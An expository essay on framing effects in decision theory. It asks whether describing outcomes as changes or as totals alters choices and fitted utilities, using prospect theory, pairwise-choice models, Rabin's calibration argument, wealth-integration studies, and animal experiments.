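# Framing effects on preference stability: whether choices and learned rewards keep their order when outcomes are described as changes or as totals

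## What it means to describe an outcome as a change or as a total

Many outcomes have two natural descriptions. Suppose a person has $1,000 and receives $500. One way to state the result is as a change: "you gain $500". Another is as a total: "you end with $1,500". The person is equally rich either way, and a simple identity ties the two statements together:

total = baseline + change

A change description states an outcome as a difference from a starting state, called the baseline, which here is $1,000. A total description states the same outcome as the resulting state. Psychologists and economists have long studied whether people choose differently depending on the description. The question now also applies to AI systems, because researchers ask language models (systems that generate text) to choose between described outcomes, and developers train other models on people's choices.

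A reader needs two of the three terms in the identity to work out the third. Someone told that "the town will get five more hospital beds" can't tell whether it will then have 25 beds or 28, since it might have started with 20 or 23. Someone told that "the town will have 28 beds" can't tell whether it will gain beds or lose them. So the two descriptions are equivalent only for a reader who knows the baseline. A reader who doesn't know it and responds to them differently has not necessarily made a mistake, because they may have assumed a different starting number of beds in each case.

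The choice of total is also not always obvious. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, note that decision analysts customarily work with total wealth. On that convention, an offer to bet $20 on a fair coin is a choice between staying at current wealth W and an even chance of moving to W + $20 or W − $20. Public health programmes have no such convention. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should evaluate one by overall mortality, by mortality from disease, or by deaths from the particular disease under study, and they leave the question open. A few hundred deaths prevented will look large next to one of these totals and negligible next to another.

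They also think that people rarely use total wealth for small sums, and see gains and losses instead. That calls for one more term. A reference point is the level from which an agent in fact judges gains and losses, and it may differ from the baseline in the text. If the mayor promised 30 beds, residents may take 28 as a shortfall of two, even though the town started with 23. (Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, builds on judgments of this sort.)

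### Orderings, utilities and invariance

A preference ordering ranks outcomes or options from better to worse. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome has the higher number. These numbers can exist only if the preferences are transitive, meaning that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A common argument for transitivity, which Tversky and Kahneman (1986) repeat in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, is that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of exchanges that ends at the option it started with.

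*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the preferences that language models state, notes that a set of preferences fixes a utility function only up to monotonic transformation, so any renumbering that keeps the order represents the same preferences. For example, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ordering as utilities of 100, 2 and 1. The distance between two outcomes' utilities has no meaning without further evidence, such as how often the agent picks one outcome over the other.

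Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. In Kahneman and Tversky's practical version, people who recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them side by side should make the same choice whichever one they see alone. Tversky and Kahneman consider this, along with the rule that one should never take an option that is worse in some respect and better in none, the most secure of the assumptions behind rational choice theory. They add that theorists usually assume it without stating it as an axiom, which is easy to do because u(25 beds) is a single number however the outcome is worded. If a council knows that its town has 20 beds, and prefers "25 beds" to a new ambulance but the ambulance to "five more beds", no utility function over outcomes fits both choices.

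A framing effect is a systematic shift in choices or ratings caused by how an outcome is described, not by the outcome itself. The shift has to be systematic because people and language models also vary in their answers to an identically worded question.

A framing effect can weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose the council chooses the beds over the ambulance 73 times in 100 when the outcomes are described as totals, and 60 times in 100 when they are described as changes. It still prefers the beds, but by a smaller margin. If the share had dropped to 45, the order would have reversed.

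The description can also change an exchange rate, which is the amount of one good that has the same utility as a given amount of another in a fitted utility function. Suppose the council's choices imply that one ambulance is worth four additional beds under total descriptions and seven under change descriptions. Under both descriptions, the council would choose the ambulance over three beds and ten beds over the ambulance. But if offered five or six beds, it would choose the beds under total descriptions and the ambulance under change descriptions. A tester who asked only about three and ten beds would miss this reversal and report a stable ordering. If the goods come in small enough units, a shift in an exchange rate always reverses the choice for some pair of outcomes. A narrower gap between two outcomes does not imply any reversal.

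*Does price framing influence empirical estimates in discrete choice experiments* reports a survey on natural preservatives in wine. Its 611 respondents completed two nearly identical rounds of choices between wines, one with actual prices and one with percentage price changes. The wine's attributes ranked similarly by importance in both rounds, but the estimated magnitudes differed, and so did willingness to pay, which is an exchange rate between money and an attribute. A researcher who looked only at the ranking would have missed this effect. The survey is only a rough test of change against total, because a percentage also requires the respondent to multiply.

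### Recovering an ordering from noisy choices

Because answers vary from one occasion to the next, an investigator who wants an ordering has to estimate it. The usual approach is to ask for many choices between pairs and to find the scores that best account for them. In the Bradley–Terry model each outcome has a score r, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

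P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score pulls ahead.

Take three outcomes for the town: 25 hospital beds (A), a new ambulance (B) and a resurfaced car park (C). The council picks A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B over C in 62 of 100. Turning the formula around, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds:

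r_A − r_B = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99

r_B − r_C = ln(62/38) ≈ 0.49

Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Setting r_C = 0 gives r_B ≈ 0.49 and r_A ≈ 1.48, and the recovered ordering is beds, ambulance, car park. The scores also predict that the council would pick the beds over the car park with a probability of about 0.815. Nobody asked the council about that pair, so asking would test the model. If the council preferred the car park to the beds 60 times in 100, its majority choices would form a cycle (beds over ambulance, ambulance over car park, car park over beds), and no set of scores could reproduce them.

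To test for a framing effect, one refits the scores to choices between the same outcomes under the other description. If A now beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, r_A − r_B falls from 0.99 to 0.41. If A wins only 45, the difference becomes −0.20 and B ranks above A.

The Thurstonian model starts from a different picture of the noise. Each outcome has a utility that varies from occasion to occasion, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and on each occasion the agent picks whichever outcome then has the higher utility. If the two utilities vary independently, the choice probability is

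P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues use this model to turn language models' pairwise choices into utilities.

Setting the variance of every outcome to one half makes the denominator equal 1. The council's 73% share then gives μ_A − μ_B ≈ 0.61, and its 62% share gives μ_B − μ_C ≈ 0.31, so the prediction for beds against car park is about 0.82. The two models use different scales, but on these data they give the same ordering and nearly the same forecast.

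The Thurstonian model adds a separate variance for each outcome. If the difference in means between the beds and the ambulance stays at 0.61 but both variances rise from one half to 2, the denominator doubles and the share choosing the beds falls from 73% to 62%, although neither outcome has become better or worse on average. A drop in a choice share under one description can therefore mean that the outcomes now seem closer in value, or only that the agent's valuations vary more. A Bradley–Terry fit records both as a smaller difference in scores. The Thurstonian model can in principle separate them, but it needs comparisons with several other outcomes, because many combinations of means and variances give the same share for a single pair.

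A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score each output or behaviour of an AI system. Each comparison records only which of two items a person preferred, so training has to recover an ordering from the comparisons. Training commonly adjusts the scores until the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

### Three contrasts that share the name "framing"

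Researchers use the word "framing" for three manipulations, and results about one may not carry over to another. The table illustrates all three with the hospital beds. In every row, the town starts with 20 beds and ends up with 25.

| Contrast | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Change or total | "The town gains 5 beds" | "The town ends with 25 beds" |
| Gain or loss | "5 beds more than the town has now" | "3 beds fewer than the mayor promised" |
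| Rewording | "The town gains 5 beds" | "The town gets 5 extra beds" |

In the gain/loss row, both versions describe the outcome as a change. The total stays fixed and the baseline moves, so 25 is a gain of 5 from 20 in one version and a loss of 3 from 28 in the other. Switching from a change to a total involves no second baseline, and the description leaves out whether the outcome was a gain or a loss.

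In the best-known framing experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told respondents that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Of the 152 who read that one programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Of another 155 who read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. On Kahneman and Tversky's reading, the outcome changes sign because the first wording counts lives saved from a state in which all 600 die, while the second counts deaths from a state in which nobody does. The two wordings may not convey exactly the same thing, however. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* finds that the pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention those saved, those not saved, or both.

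An outcome can be worded positively or negatively even when the text describes no change. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, some respondents read how many of 100 lung cancer patients were alive at various points after surgery or radiation therapy, while others read how many had died. Both versions gave running totals. Radiation was favoured by 18% of respondents who saw survival figures and 44% of those who saw mortality figures, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

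The same kind of contrast can change how much of one thing people will give up for another. In a survey about bowel cancer screening with 1,157 returned questionnaires, *Does Attribute Framing in Discrete Choice Experiments Influence Willingness to Pay* found that describing a test by attributes such as "cancers found" rather than "cancers missed" significantly changed estimates of how much people would pay and how much harm they would accept for a given benefit.

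Rewording is the mildest manipulation because it leaves the baseline, sign and form of the outcome unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording of the question in a check they called "framing variations", for instance asking "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?". The fitted utilities of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, correlated highly across such versions. These correlations do not show whether either model would rank "you gain $500" and "you end with $1,500" alike.

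Most published studies of framing seem to test gain against loss or plain rewording. The typology in Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, offers some evidence of this, though it does not count studies. It divides framing effects into three kinds, according to whether the wording affects willingness to take a risk, the evaluation of an object's characteristics, or the persuasiveness of a message. All three contrast positive with negative wording, so the typology has no separate category for comparing changes with totals.

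Researchers have tested that comparison directly in pricing. In *When "more" seems like less*, Allard, Hardisty and Griffin (2019) compared offers of a premium product "for $20 more" with offers of the same product "for $60 total". If the standard version costs $40, the two phrases describe the same price, and the buyer knows the baseline. More people chose the premium product when they saw the price difference. The effect persisted when the total cost of the purchase was also displayed, so missing information is unlikely to explain it. Allard and colleagues attribute it to attention, because buyers focus on the number they are shown and $20 is smaller than $60. The effect was weaker among people who decided slowly and with effort. It also appeared to be specific to prices, so it is uncertain how far it applies to choices over beds, lives or wealth.

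## How judging from a reference point reverses choices

Some outcomes keep their order under either description. Suppose a town with 20 hospital beds can gain either five or eight more. Eight is the larger change and 28 is the larger total, and adding the same 20 to both numbers can't alter which is larger. For any common baseline b,

x > y exactly when b + x > b + y

So any function that increases with the change ranks sure amounts of one good in the same order as any function that increases with the total. The two functions can have very different shapes. An agent might score totals on a straight line and changes on a curve that is nearly flat for gains and steep for losses, and it would still take eight beds over five both times. (If its choices are noisy, the flat curve will produce more slips, because the two scores lie closer together.)

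The word "increasing" matters because more isn't always better. Someone who likes a room at 21 degrees, and whose room is at 18, will prefer three degrees of warming to six. Suppose an agent judges totals by how close they are to 21, but treats more warming as better when it reads about changes. It will choose 21 degrees over 24 when the options are described as totals, and six degrees of warming over three when they are described as changes, even though both outcomes are certain and the baseline is the same.

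### Where the order can change

Changes and totals can rank options differently when the options start from different baselines. Suppose a donor can pay for five beds in a town that has 20, or for three beds in a town that has 28. The first option adds more beds, but the second leaves its town with the larger total, 31 against 25. The rankings conflict because each total leaves out the other town's beds. When both towns are counted, the first option leaves 53 beds (25 and 28) and the second leaves 51 (20 and 31), so the first ranks higher by either measure.

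Percentages can also change the order of options. Dividing every change by the same positive baseline preserves their order, but dividing by different baselines can reverse it. A 50% increase on 20 beds adds 10 beds, while a 10% increase on 200 beds adds 20. People sometimes judge by proportions even when the text states amounts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked whether respondents would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said they would, but only 29% did when it cost $125, although the trip would leave them $5 richer in both cases.

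Choices about trading one good for another can also reverse. Suppose the town has 20 beds and two ambulances, and could exchange three beds for a third ambulance. It values a bed at 1 and an ambulance at 4. Judged by totals, keeping what it has scores 20 + 8 = 28 and trading scores 17 + 12 = 29, so it should trade. If it instead judges changes and counts every loss 2.25 times, the trade scores 4 − 6.75 = −2.75, and the town refuses. If it had started with 17 beds and three ambulances, it would also refuse the opposite trade, at 3 − 9 = −6. The loss multiplier makes the town prefer whichever bundle it already owns. If it judged changes without the multiplier, the original trade would score 4 − 3 = +1 and the town would accept.

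Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found such a pattern in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave some participants a mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others, the "choosers", had no mug and said at which prices they would take the mug and at which they would take the money. Both groups were choosing between the same final outcomes, a mug or cash, but the median price was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. Researchers still dispute how much of such gaps comes from loss aversion. Plott and Zeiler (2005) compared sellers with buyers and found no significant gap once participants had training, paid practice and anonymity.

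The guarantee also fails under risk, because an agent that ranks gambles by expected score is averaging, and an average depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Two agents that both prefer more money can therefore choose differently between a sure 500 and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. An agent takes the sure 500 if each extra unit of money adds less to its score than the last, and takes the gamble if each adds more.

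### The same totals from two baselines

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups of respondents problems with different reference points. One group imagined receiving 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. The other group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000.

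| Initial gift | Sure option | Gamble | Respondents | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Gain 500 (total 1,500) | Gain 1,000 or nothing (total 2,000 or 1,000) | 70 | 84% | 16% |
| 2,000 | Lose 500 (total 1,500) | Lose 1,000 or nothing (total 1,000 or 2,000) | 68 | 31% | 69% |

Both sure options leave a final total of 1,500, and both gambles leave 1,000 or 2,000 with equal probability. If the two groups were alike, at least 53 people in 100 would have switched between the sure option and the gamble depending on which problem they were given.

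No utility function over totals fits both majorities. With the commonly used logarithmic function, the sure 1,500 scores ln(1,500) ≈ 7.313 and the gamble scores (ln 1,000 + ln 2,000)/2 ≈ 7.254, so the sure option scores higher both times. With a function that curves the other way, the gamble scores higher both times.

Prospect theory assigns value to changes from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), using the median estimates from 25 graduate students:

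v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25·|x|^0.88 for losses

Before any probability weighting, the sure option in the gain problem has a value of 500^0.88 ≈ 237, and the gamble has a value of half of 1,000^0.88, or about 218. In the loss problem, the sure option has a value of about −534 and the gamble about −491. The value is therefore higher for the sure option in the gain problem and for the gamble in the loss problem, which matches the majority choices.

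The choice reverses because the exponent, 0.88, is less than 1. Each further unit of gain therefore adds less value than the one before, and each further unit of loss hurts less, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky call diminishing sensitivity. Gaining 1,000 is worth less than twice as much as gaining 500, so a sure gain of 500 is better than a half chance of gaining 1,000. Losing 1,000 is likewise less than twice as bad as losing 500, so a half chance of losing 1,000 is better than a sure loss of 500.

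Loss aversion, the factor of 2.25 by which a loss outweighs an equal gain, is the best-known part of the theory, but it plays no role in this reversal. It multiplies both options in the loss problem, so it can't change which is better. It matters when one gamble contains both a gain and a loss. Suppose a third group had imagined receiving 1,500 and chosen between keeping it and an even chance of winning or losing 500. The possible totals are the same as in the other two problems. Keeping the money scores 0 and the bet scores (237 − 534)/2 ≈ −148, so the model predicts that people will refuse the bet, with a much wider gap between the scores than in the gain problem.

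The full theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. With the 1992 estimates, a one-half chance counts for about 0.42 if the outcome is a gain and 0.45 if it is a loss. The gambles then score about 184 and −446, and the preference becomes stronger in both problems. (Researchers have since fitted the same theory to the choices of language models.)

The reversal would not occur if respondents added the gift to the outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky propose that people simplify a choice by discarding whatever the options share, which they call the isolation effect. The sure option and the gamble both include the gift, so people ignore it and compare a sure gain of 500 with a chance of 1,000 in one problem, and the corresponding losses in the other.

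Kahneman and Tversky saw the same simplification with probabilities. Respondents imagined a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending in the first stage with nothing. Before it began, they had to choose whether they would take 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000 if they reached the second stage. Of 141 people, 78% chose the 3,000. Over the whole game, the options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky offered those odds directly to 95 people, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. Respondents in the two-stage game seem to have ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options.

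The choices in the 1979 pair were hypothetical, although the sums were not trivial (a typical family in Israel, where the respondents lived, had a net income of about 3,000 a month). A more important limit is that both problems describe outcomes as changes. Like the disease problem, the pair compares gains with losses rather than changes with totals. The results show that most people did not work out the totals, since anyone who had done so would have seen the same problem twice. We still can't tell from them what people would have chosen if the text had offered "1,500 for sure, or an even chance of 1,000 and 2,000".

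### Rabin's argument against utility of total wealth

Even the gain problem is hard to explain with a utility function over totals, because people own things besides the gift. If a respondent has 50,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, the first gift plus the sure option leaves them with 51,500, while the first gift plus the gamble leaves them with 51,000 or 52,000. The gamble is worth as much to them as a sure total of 51,497.57. They would therefore give up less than 2.50 to avoid a risk of 500 either way, which seems too little to explain why 84% of people chose the sure option.

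One could assume a more sharply curved function. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, shows why this doesn't help. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so at any level of wealth w. If she maximises the expected utility U of total wealth, then

U(w + 110) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 100)

For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The left side is therefore at least 110 times the value of a dollar at w + 110, and the right side is at most 100 times the value of a dollar at w − 100. So a dollar at w + 110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at w − 100.

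These two points are $210 apart, and the argument applies again from the next starting point. Each additional $210 of wealth therefore reduces the value of a further dollar to at most 10/11 of what it was. After $2,100, a further dollar is worth at most 39% of its original value, and after $21,000, less than 1/13,000.

Under these assumptions, further gains soon add almost no value. Let m be the value of a dollar at her current wealth. The next $210 is worth at most 210m, and each further $210 is worth at most 10/11 of the limit for the one before, so no gain, however large, is worth more than 2,310m. The value of a dollar also grows by at least a tenth with every $210 she loses, so losing $1,680, or eight steps of $210, takes away more than 2,310m. She must therefore turn down an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any sum. Rabin's tighter bounds reduce the loss to $1,000.

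The result doesn't require her to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. In *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk*, Andersen, Cox and colleagues repeat an example of Rabin's in which she refuses it only when she has between $100 and $300,000. If she has $290,000, she must still refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

A function over changes avoids this difficulty. With the 1992 parameters, the $100/$110 bet scores about −33 and the person declines it. She accepts a possible loss of $1,000 once the possible gain exceeds roughly $2,500. The calibration argument fails because the kink in her curve is at her current wealth and moves when her wealth changes. Her refusals of the small bet at many wealth levels therefore reflect the same kink and don't constrain how she values totals far from her current wealth.

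Rabin takes the paradox as a reason to give up expected utility as a description of such choices. Andersen and colleagues point out that his argument also assumes that people add prizes to their wealth, which the axioms of expected utility do not require. They also note that models based on prizes alone have calibration problems of their own. Researchers can measure whether people add prizes to their wealth, though whether "expected utility of changes" still deserves the name is partly a matter of terminology.

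### Do people add a prize to their wealth?

A simple way to express the question is to give wealth a weight ω in the utility function,

u(ωW + y)

where W is wealth and y is the prize. At ω = 1 the person judges the total. At ω = 0 she looks at the prize alone, which economists call narrow framing. Values in between mean that she adds part of her wealth.

Estimating ω requires data on both gambles and wealth, and experimenters rarely have data on wealth. In early 2015, Andersen and colleagues asked 442 adults from Greater Copenhagen to make 60 choices each between lotteries with prizes from 0 to 6,750 kroner. Each participant had a 10% chance of being paid for one of those choices. The researchers then matched the participants with Danish government records of their homes, pensions, bank deposits, shares, cars and debts. Net wealth averaged about 3.07 million kroner, or roughly $463,000.

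The estimate of ω was 0.000006, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.77). Multiplied by average wealth, it comes to 19 kroner, so on average participants chose as if they owned less than three dollars. Andersen and colleagues used a more general utility function than the one above, which allowed a krone of wealth to be an imperfect substitute for a krone of prize money, but this hardly matters when wealth gets so little weight. When they fitted the model to each person separately, 77% acted as if they had less than 10 kroner, and nobody added their full wealth to the prizes.

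In the fitted model, an even chance of 100 or 1,000 kroner is worth a sure 402 to the average participant, well below its expected value of 550. If all of her wealth were added to each outcome and the curvature stayed the same, the gamble would be worth within a few hundredths of a krone of 550.

A further test with 220 of the participants varied the amounts at stake. Each made six choices such as "2,700 kroner for sure, or 2,540 or 2,880 with equal chances", and the full set of choices covered 17 levels of the sure amount. Andersen and colleagues avoided presenting the risky outcomes as deviations from the sure one, so participants read something closer to descriptions of totals, at least of what they would take home from the experiment. The participants remained risk averse throughout, with no significant decline as the amounts rose. This supports Rabin's starting assumption over the range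 tested. If people also added their full wealth to these amounts when choosing, his paradox would apply to them.

The main estimate compares richer people with poorer ones. Someone who judges totals should take more risks with a given prize when she is rich, since the prize changes her wealth by a smaller proportion. But wealthy people might also differ in temperament, and Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between wealth and caution could distort ω. Another possible problem is that most of the assets were pensions and houses, which are hard to spend. However, participants who held more of their wealth in deposits, bonds and shares were, if anything, closer to ignoring their wealth.

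Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025), in *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments*, repeated the analysis with three earlier experiments on members of a representative Dutch panel. The experiments took place in 2009, 2012 and 2013, with mostly different participants and different kinds of lottery. The largest included more than 3,000 people. Participants reported their own wealth. These reports are less accurate than tax data, but Gu and colleagues argue that they are no less relevant, because people's choices may depend on what they believe they own.

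The weight on both personal and household wealth was below 0.001 in all three experiments. The largest estimate for monthly income was 0.007, or €7 out of every €1,000. Many of the income estimates differed significantly from zero, so we can't say people ignored their income entirely, but the amounts are tiny. Results differed little between experiments that paid participants and those that used hypothetical prizes.

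Gu and colleagues found one exception, among participants in the 2009 experiment who faced hypothetical prizes between €750 and €9,750, 150 times larger than those other participants saw. For this group, the estimated weight on personal income was 0.295. People may begin to think about their other money when the stakes resemble a few months' pay. But this is weak evidence, because the group's weights on household income and both measures of wealth stayed at 0.002 or less. A more flexible model, like the Danish one, also gave some larger weights, but most were too uncertain to rule out zero.

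Together, the two studies make a strong case that people who read about modest prizes don't add up their wealth unprompted. They don't show that people would choose differently if someone did the addition for them, because neither study offered a choice between "ending with 3,075,678 kroner" and a gamble over two similar figures.

### When the reference point is an expectation

So far the reference point has been the respondent's current position, including any gift. This is an assumption about how respondents think, and the explanation of the 1979 results depends on it. If respondents had not yet adjusted to the gift and still judged outcomes from their position before it, every outcome in both problems would be a gain of between 1,000 and 2,000. The sure 1,500 would score about 624 and the gamble about 620, so the value function would rank the sure option slightly higher in both problems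 and would not predict the reversal.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that the reference point is what a person recently expected to get. Their utility has two parts:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is the outcome, r is the expected outcome, m is ordinary utility, and μ is a function of gains and losses that is steeper for losses. The first term depends on the total, and the second depends on how it differs from expectations.

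Let m be the amount of money received, and let μ weight gains by 1 and losses by 2.25. For an employee who expected no bonus and gets 500, the score is 500 + 500 = 1,000. For one who expected 1,000 and gets 500, it is 500 − 1,125 = −625. The announcement "you gain 500" is true for both, but only the first employee experiences a gain. If the expectation is fixed, larger bonuses still score higher than smaller ones, so the guarantee holds for sure amounts of one good.

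When a person is unsure what to expect, the model compares each possible outcome with each outcome she thought possible, weighted by its probability. The model also requires her expectations to match her behaviour, so she can't expect to buy a pair of shoes if she foresees leaving without them. This can make her preferences depend on her plans. If she expects to buy the shoes, going home without them feels like a loss, and she will pay more for them than if she had expected to buy nothing.

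The experimental evidence is mixed. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave participants an item and varied the probability that they could exchange it. Participants with a lower chance of exchanging the item were more inclined to keep it, as the theory implies. Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, also varied expectations but found little effect on choices. Participants' choices depended instead on which item the experimenters had assigned them.

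If Kőszegi and Rabin are even partly right, an experimenter can't set the reference point just by printing a baseline, or remove it by printing only a total. A reader who expected 2,000 and sees "you end with 1,500" may well feel a loss of 500.

### Price differences

A direct comparison of changes with totals also shows that reference points aren't the only source of framing effects. Allard and colleagues found that buyers chose the premium product more often when it was offered "for $20 more" than "for $60 total", but the most natural application of prospect theory's value function gives the wrong prediction for this choice.

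Take a standard version at $40. If the buyer treats the $40 as already spent, the upgrade is a loss of 20, which scores about −31. If she counts each price as a loss from zero, the standard version scores about −58 and the premium version about −83, so upgrading costs her only 25. The upgrade should therefore look more painful as "$20 more", and fewer people should choose it. (Diminishing sensitivity is responsible again, since the first $20 of a loss hurts more than the step from $40 to $60.)

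Allard and colleagues' attention account fits better. It requires only that the buyer fail to subtract the full price of the standard product from the 60, with no kink or curve in how the buyer values money. So a difference in choices between change and total descriptions doesn't by itself establish that the chooser has a reference point in prospect theory's sense.

### Monkeys and starlings

Experimenters can test framing in animals, which can't read descriptions, by showing them a starting amount of food and then adding or removing some. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught capuchin monkeys to exchange tokens for pieces of apple. One trader showed one piece and added another half of the time. A second trader showed two pieces and took one away half of the time. Both traders gave one or two pieces with equal probability, but the monkeys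 chose the trader who started with one piece in about 71% of trials.

A later experiment by the same group resembles the 1979 pair more closely. In *The Evolution of Decision-Making Under Risk* (2011), Lakshminarayanan, Chen and Santos had monkeys choose between a safe trader, who always handed over two pieces of food, and a risky one, who handed over one or three. In one condition, both traders first showed one piece and then added to it. In the other, both first showed three and then took some away. The monkeys chose the risky trader more often when the traders took food away.

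The monkeys may not have been reacting to losses. In *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, Silberberg and colleagues (2008) argued that the traders in the 2006 study also differed in how long the monkey had to wait for its food. They reported experiments with monkeys and humans that fit this explanation. The samples were also small, as is usual with trained primates.

In *Framing Effects and Risky Decisions in Starlings*, Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) set the reference point by training starlings to expect either more or less food than they would later be offered. The birds then chose between fixed and variable amounts. They took significantly more risks when the outcomes fell short of what they expected than when the outcomes exceeded it. But they weren't significantly risk averse in the favourable condition, so they showed only half of the human pattern. Marsh and Kacelnik also had another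 possible explanation for the shift, that an animal's memory of an amount becomes less precise as the amount grows.

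## When two descriptions carry the same information

Economists usually regard a choice that changes with the wording as an error. Such a choice violates description invariance, which the economist Kenneth Arrow called extensionality. One practical argument for description invariance is that an agent that violates it can end up worse off just because of how its options are worded.

The council prefers "25 beds" to a new ambulance, but the ambulance to "five more beds". Suppose it has already ordered the ambulance. A supplier offers to replace the order with one that gives the town "25 beds", for a $100 fee, and the council accepts. The supplier then describes the same beds as "five more beds" and offers to switch the order back to the ambulance for another $100. If the council accepts again, it is back to its original order and has lost $200.

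A real council would probably notice. But people can also lose money this way when nobody is trying to exploit them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then answer both:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (84%) took the sure gain, and most (87%) gambled on the loss. In all, 73% combined these two answers, and only 3% combined the risky gain with the sure loss. Adding up the outcomes gives:

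| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss (73% of people) | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss (3% of people) | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The odds are the same in both rows, but both amounts are $10 worse in the more popular row. A 25% chance of $1,000 is worth $250 on average, so people who take the sure $240 give up $10 on average to avoid a risk. They then accept an equally large risk when they gamble on the loss. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined figures, everyone chose the better combination. A smaller version with real money produced the same pattern.

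People who added up the outcomes before choosing would have seen the missing $10. An agent that ranked gambles by average payoff would have avoided the $10 loss without adding up the outcomes, because it would have preferred the risky gain to the sure $240. Tversky and Kahneman argue that most people neither add up the outcomes nor rank gambles by average payoff.

Inconsistent judgments can also make a policy impossible to write. Suppose a childless family pays more tax than a family with two children. We can call the difference an exemption for parents or a premium on the childless, depending on which family is the baseline. Tversky and Kahneman recount that the economist Thomas Schelling found his students rejected a larger exemption for rich parents than for poor ones, but wanted a larger premium on the childless rich than on the childless poor. The exemption and the premium are the same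 amount, so no tax table can satisfy both judgments.

### What the speaker's wording gives away

These arguments assume that the two descriptions tell the reader the same thing. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that they often don't. Two statements are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, as with "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die". But a doctor may mention survival because the treatment saves more patients than the usual one. A patient who picks up on this learns something relevant from the doctor's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, and they hold that two descriptions should have to produce the same choice only if they convey the same relevant information.

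An experiment by McKenzie and Nelson shows how a description can reveal a baseline. When a four-ounce cup held two ounces of water, people were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had previously been full than if it had been empty. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess how much water the cup held before. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* distinguishes a reference point that a speaker communicates in this way from the one in prospect theory, which considers only the chooser.

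A speaker's wording can also reveal their opinion. In an earlier study, participants gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then asked other people to describe a team's record to a manager, and those who had read that the team was strong were more likely to mention its successes. The larger budget may therefore be a sensible response to an implied recommendation.

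The same could happen with changes and totals. A mayor might announce "five more beds" because the increase is unusually large, or "25 beds" because neighbouring towns have fewer. This is a guess, since the experiments on leakage compared positive with negative wording. If it is right, printing the baseline in both announcements would remove only part of the difference between them. Readers would know how many beds the town had before, but they might still infer from the wording what the mayor thinks of the result.

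Information leaked by a speaker's wording justifies a framing effect only if whatever led the speaker to pick that wording is also a good reason for the listener's choice. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this for choices between a sure option and a gamble. Each version of the problem uses the same word, "saved" or "die", for both options, so it isn't clear why "saved" should count as a recommendation of the sure one.

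### Caring about the change itself

People who care about how an outcome came about, as well as the outcome itself, can reasonably judge two towns with the same number of hospital beds differently. A town that closes three of its 20 beds may have to move three patients out, while a town that has always had 17 moves nobody. A promise can also matter, as when residents who were promised 30 beds get 28.

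Such preferences are compatible with description invariance, because the outcomes differ in more than the number of beds. One can include the closure in the outcome and give "17 beds after closing three" a lower utility than "17 beds as before". But a person who minds the closure when she reads "the town loses three beds" should mind it as much when she reads "the town had 20 beds and ends with 17". If she minds it only in the first case, her concern for the patients doesn't explain her choices.

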